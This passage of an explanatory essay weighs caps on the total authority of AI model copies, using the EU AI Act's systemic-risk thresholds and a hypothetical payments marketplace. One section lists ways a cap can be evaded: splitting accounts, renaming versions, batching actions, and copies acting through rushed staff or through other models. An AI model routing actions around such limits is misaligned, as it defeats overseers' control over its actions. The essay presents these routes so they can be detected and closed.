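The EU AI Act also combines a simple numerical threshold with a broader judgment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex XIII, lists these grounds, including the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it.

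The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that either condition is enough, so a model trained with little compute can still be designated. Within Annex XIII, though, the Commission makes an "overall assessment", which could let one criterion offset another. That flexibility seems fine for deciding which models deserve attention, because the Commission has time to think, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a payment should go out in the next second.

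Neither part of the EU rule sets a cap. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations brings extra duties, and running more copies of it doesn't change that count. Annex XIII comes closer to measuring total authority, because it presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But this test counts businesses rather than copies, so 10,000 shops with one copy each would meet it, while the marketplace, with 200,000 copies, would count as a single business.

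Composite scores are more useful for following broad trends. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would track how power is shifting among the groups that shape AI. The index has not produced any measurements yet, and it would measure organizations instead of copies of a model.

### How firms could game a cap

Each way of getting around the cap tends to leave a mismatch between two records, so the company should keep several records and have different people control different ones.

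*Splitting accounts* multiplies a limit. If the marketplace moved its payments copies into five subsidiaries, each with a daily ceiling of $40 million, they could send $200 million a day. A rising number of accounts that draw on the same cash or follow the same managers' instructions is the sign of splitting. Röttger and colleagues recommend counting API users instead of API keys (the passwords that software uses to connect), partly because one user can create many keys.

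Renaming a version can reset its total, just as a new release can. The sign is that the old version's readings fall on the same day the new version's readings begin, and both versions use the same logins. Applying the cap to logins and bank accounts instead of the model's name removes the benefit of renaming.

When copies *batch their actions*, for example by running one script that makes a thousand refunds, the number of tool calls falls but the effects don't. The company can look for this by comparing its log with the bank's to see whether the number of payments per call has risen.

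Copies can also *act through people*. On the day of the sale, 600 careful approvals should take staff about 50 hours of work. If they spend only two hours on them, each approval gets 12 seconds, and the clerk in the first row of the outcome table is no longer much of a safeguard. Another sign that copies are acting through people is a rise in payments sent by staff, rather than by a copy, soon after they talk to one.

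*Acting through other models* is harder to notice. Suppose the model's own payments drop from $24 million to $9 million a day, but the shops still receive $24 million. Another agent is probably sending the other $15 million, perhaps at the first model's request. A ceiling at the gateway on all automated payments, whichever model sends them, would still limit the total.

A poorly chosen unit can distort a cap even if nobody tries to cheat. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits for training, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity.

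For example, suppose two models each have a total prediction error of 700 units on the same text. One splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its average error per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) is 0.70. The other splits it into 1,300 tokens, so its average is 0.54 and it seems much closer to the limit. A developer could therefore move a model's score away from the limit by using fewer, longer tokens. Dividing the total error by the number of characters in a shared text would avoid this particular problem.

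### Three objections

A cap reduces the useful work an AI system can do. The payments ceiling would take relatively little staff time, about 600 hours a year over 12 busy days. The changes to access could take much more. If the software copies used to make 200 legitimate requests a day to the live database, and an engineer now spends ten minutes on each, that is 33 hours of work every day. But the cap covers only six outcomes, and the company can look for less disruptive ways to prevent them. A version of the database with names and addresses removed might satisfy most of those requests. Some loss will remain, and a company that can't tolerate it should say openly which outcome the model can still cause.

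Rivals may not have a cap, so customers who leave the marketplace because its payments are slower may move to a less careful company, and the overall risk could rise. Pachocki's proposal is meant to apply across the industry for this sort of reason, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the proposal includes no initial limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that it doesn't specify who would verify compliance.

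The marketplace has good reason to act alone on some outcomes. Losing more than $40 million or the record of its debts would ruin it whatever its rivals do. The argument for acting alone is much weaker for harm to other people, such as dangerous advice, because the cap burdens the company while most of the benefit goes to others. Those outcomes need a rule that binds every firm, like the market access rule for brokers.

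The hardest objection to answer is that a number can make people stop looking for risks. Banks had reassuring ratios before the 2008 financial crisis. Perplexity could mislead in a similar way. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its capabilities without lowering its perplexity. The marketplace's "one outcome out of six" has the same weakness, since it covers only the outcomes somebody listed and the routes somebody found.

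The company can reduce this danger by publishing the list next to the number and by paying people to try to prove the number wrong. Before each quarterly review, it could give a small team the copies' logins and a week to cause any of the six outcomes in a test version of its systems. If the team finds a way to reach the offline backups, the count rises to two, even if every other reading is well below its ceiling.
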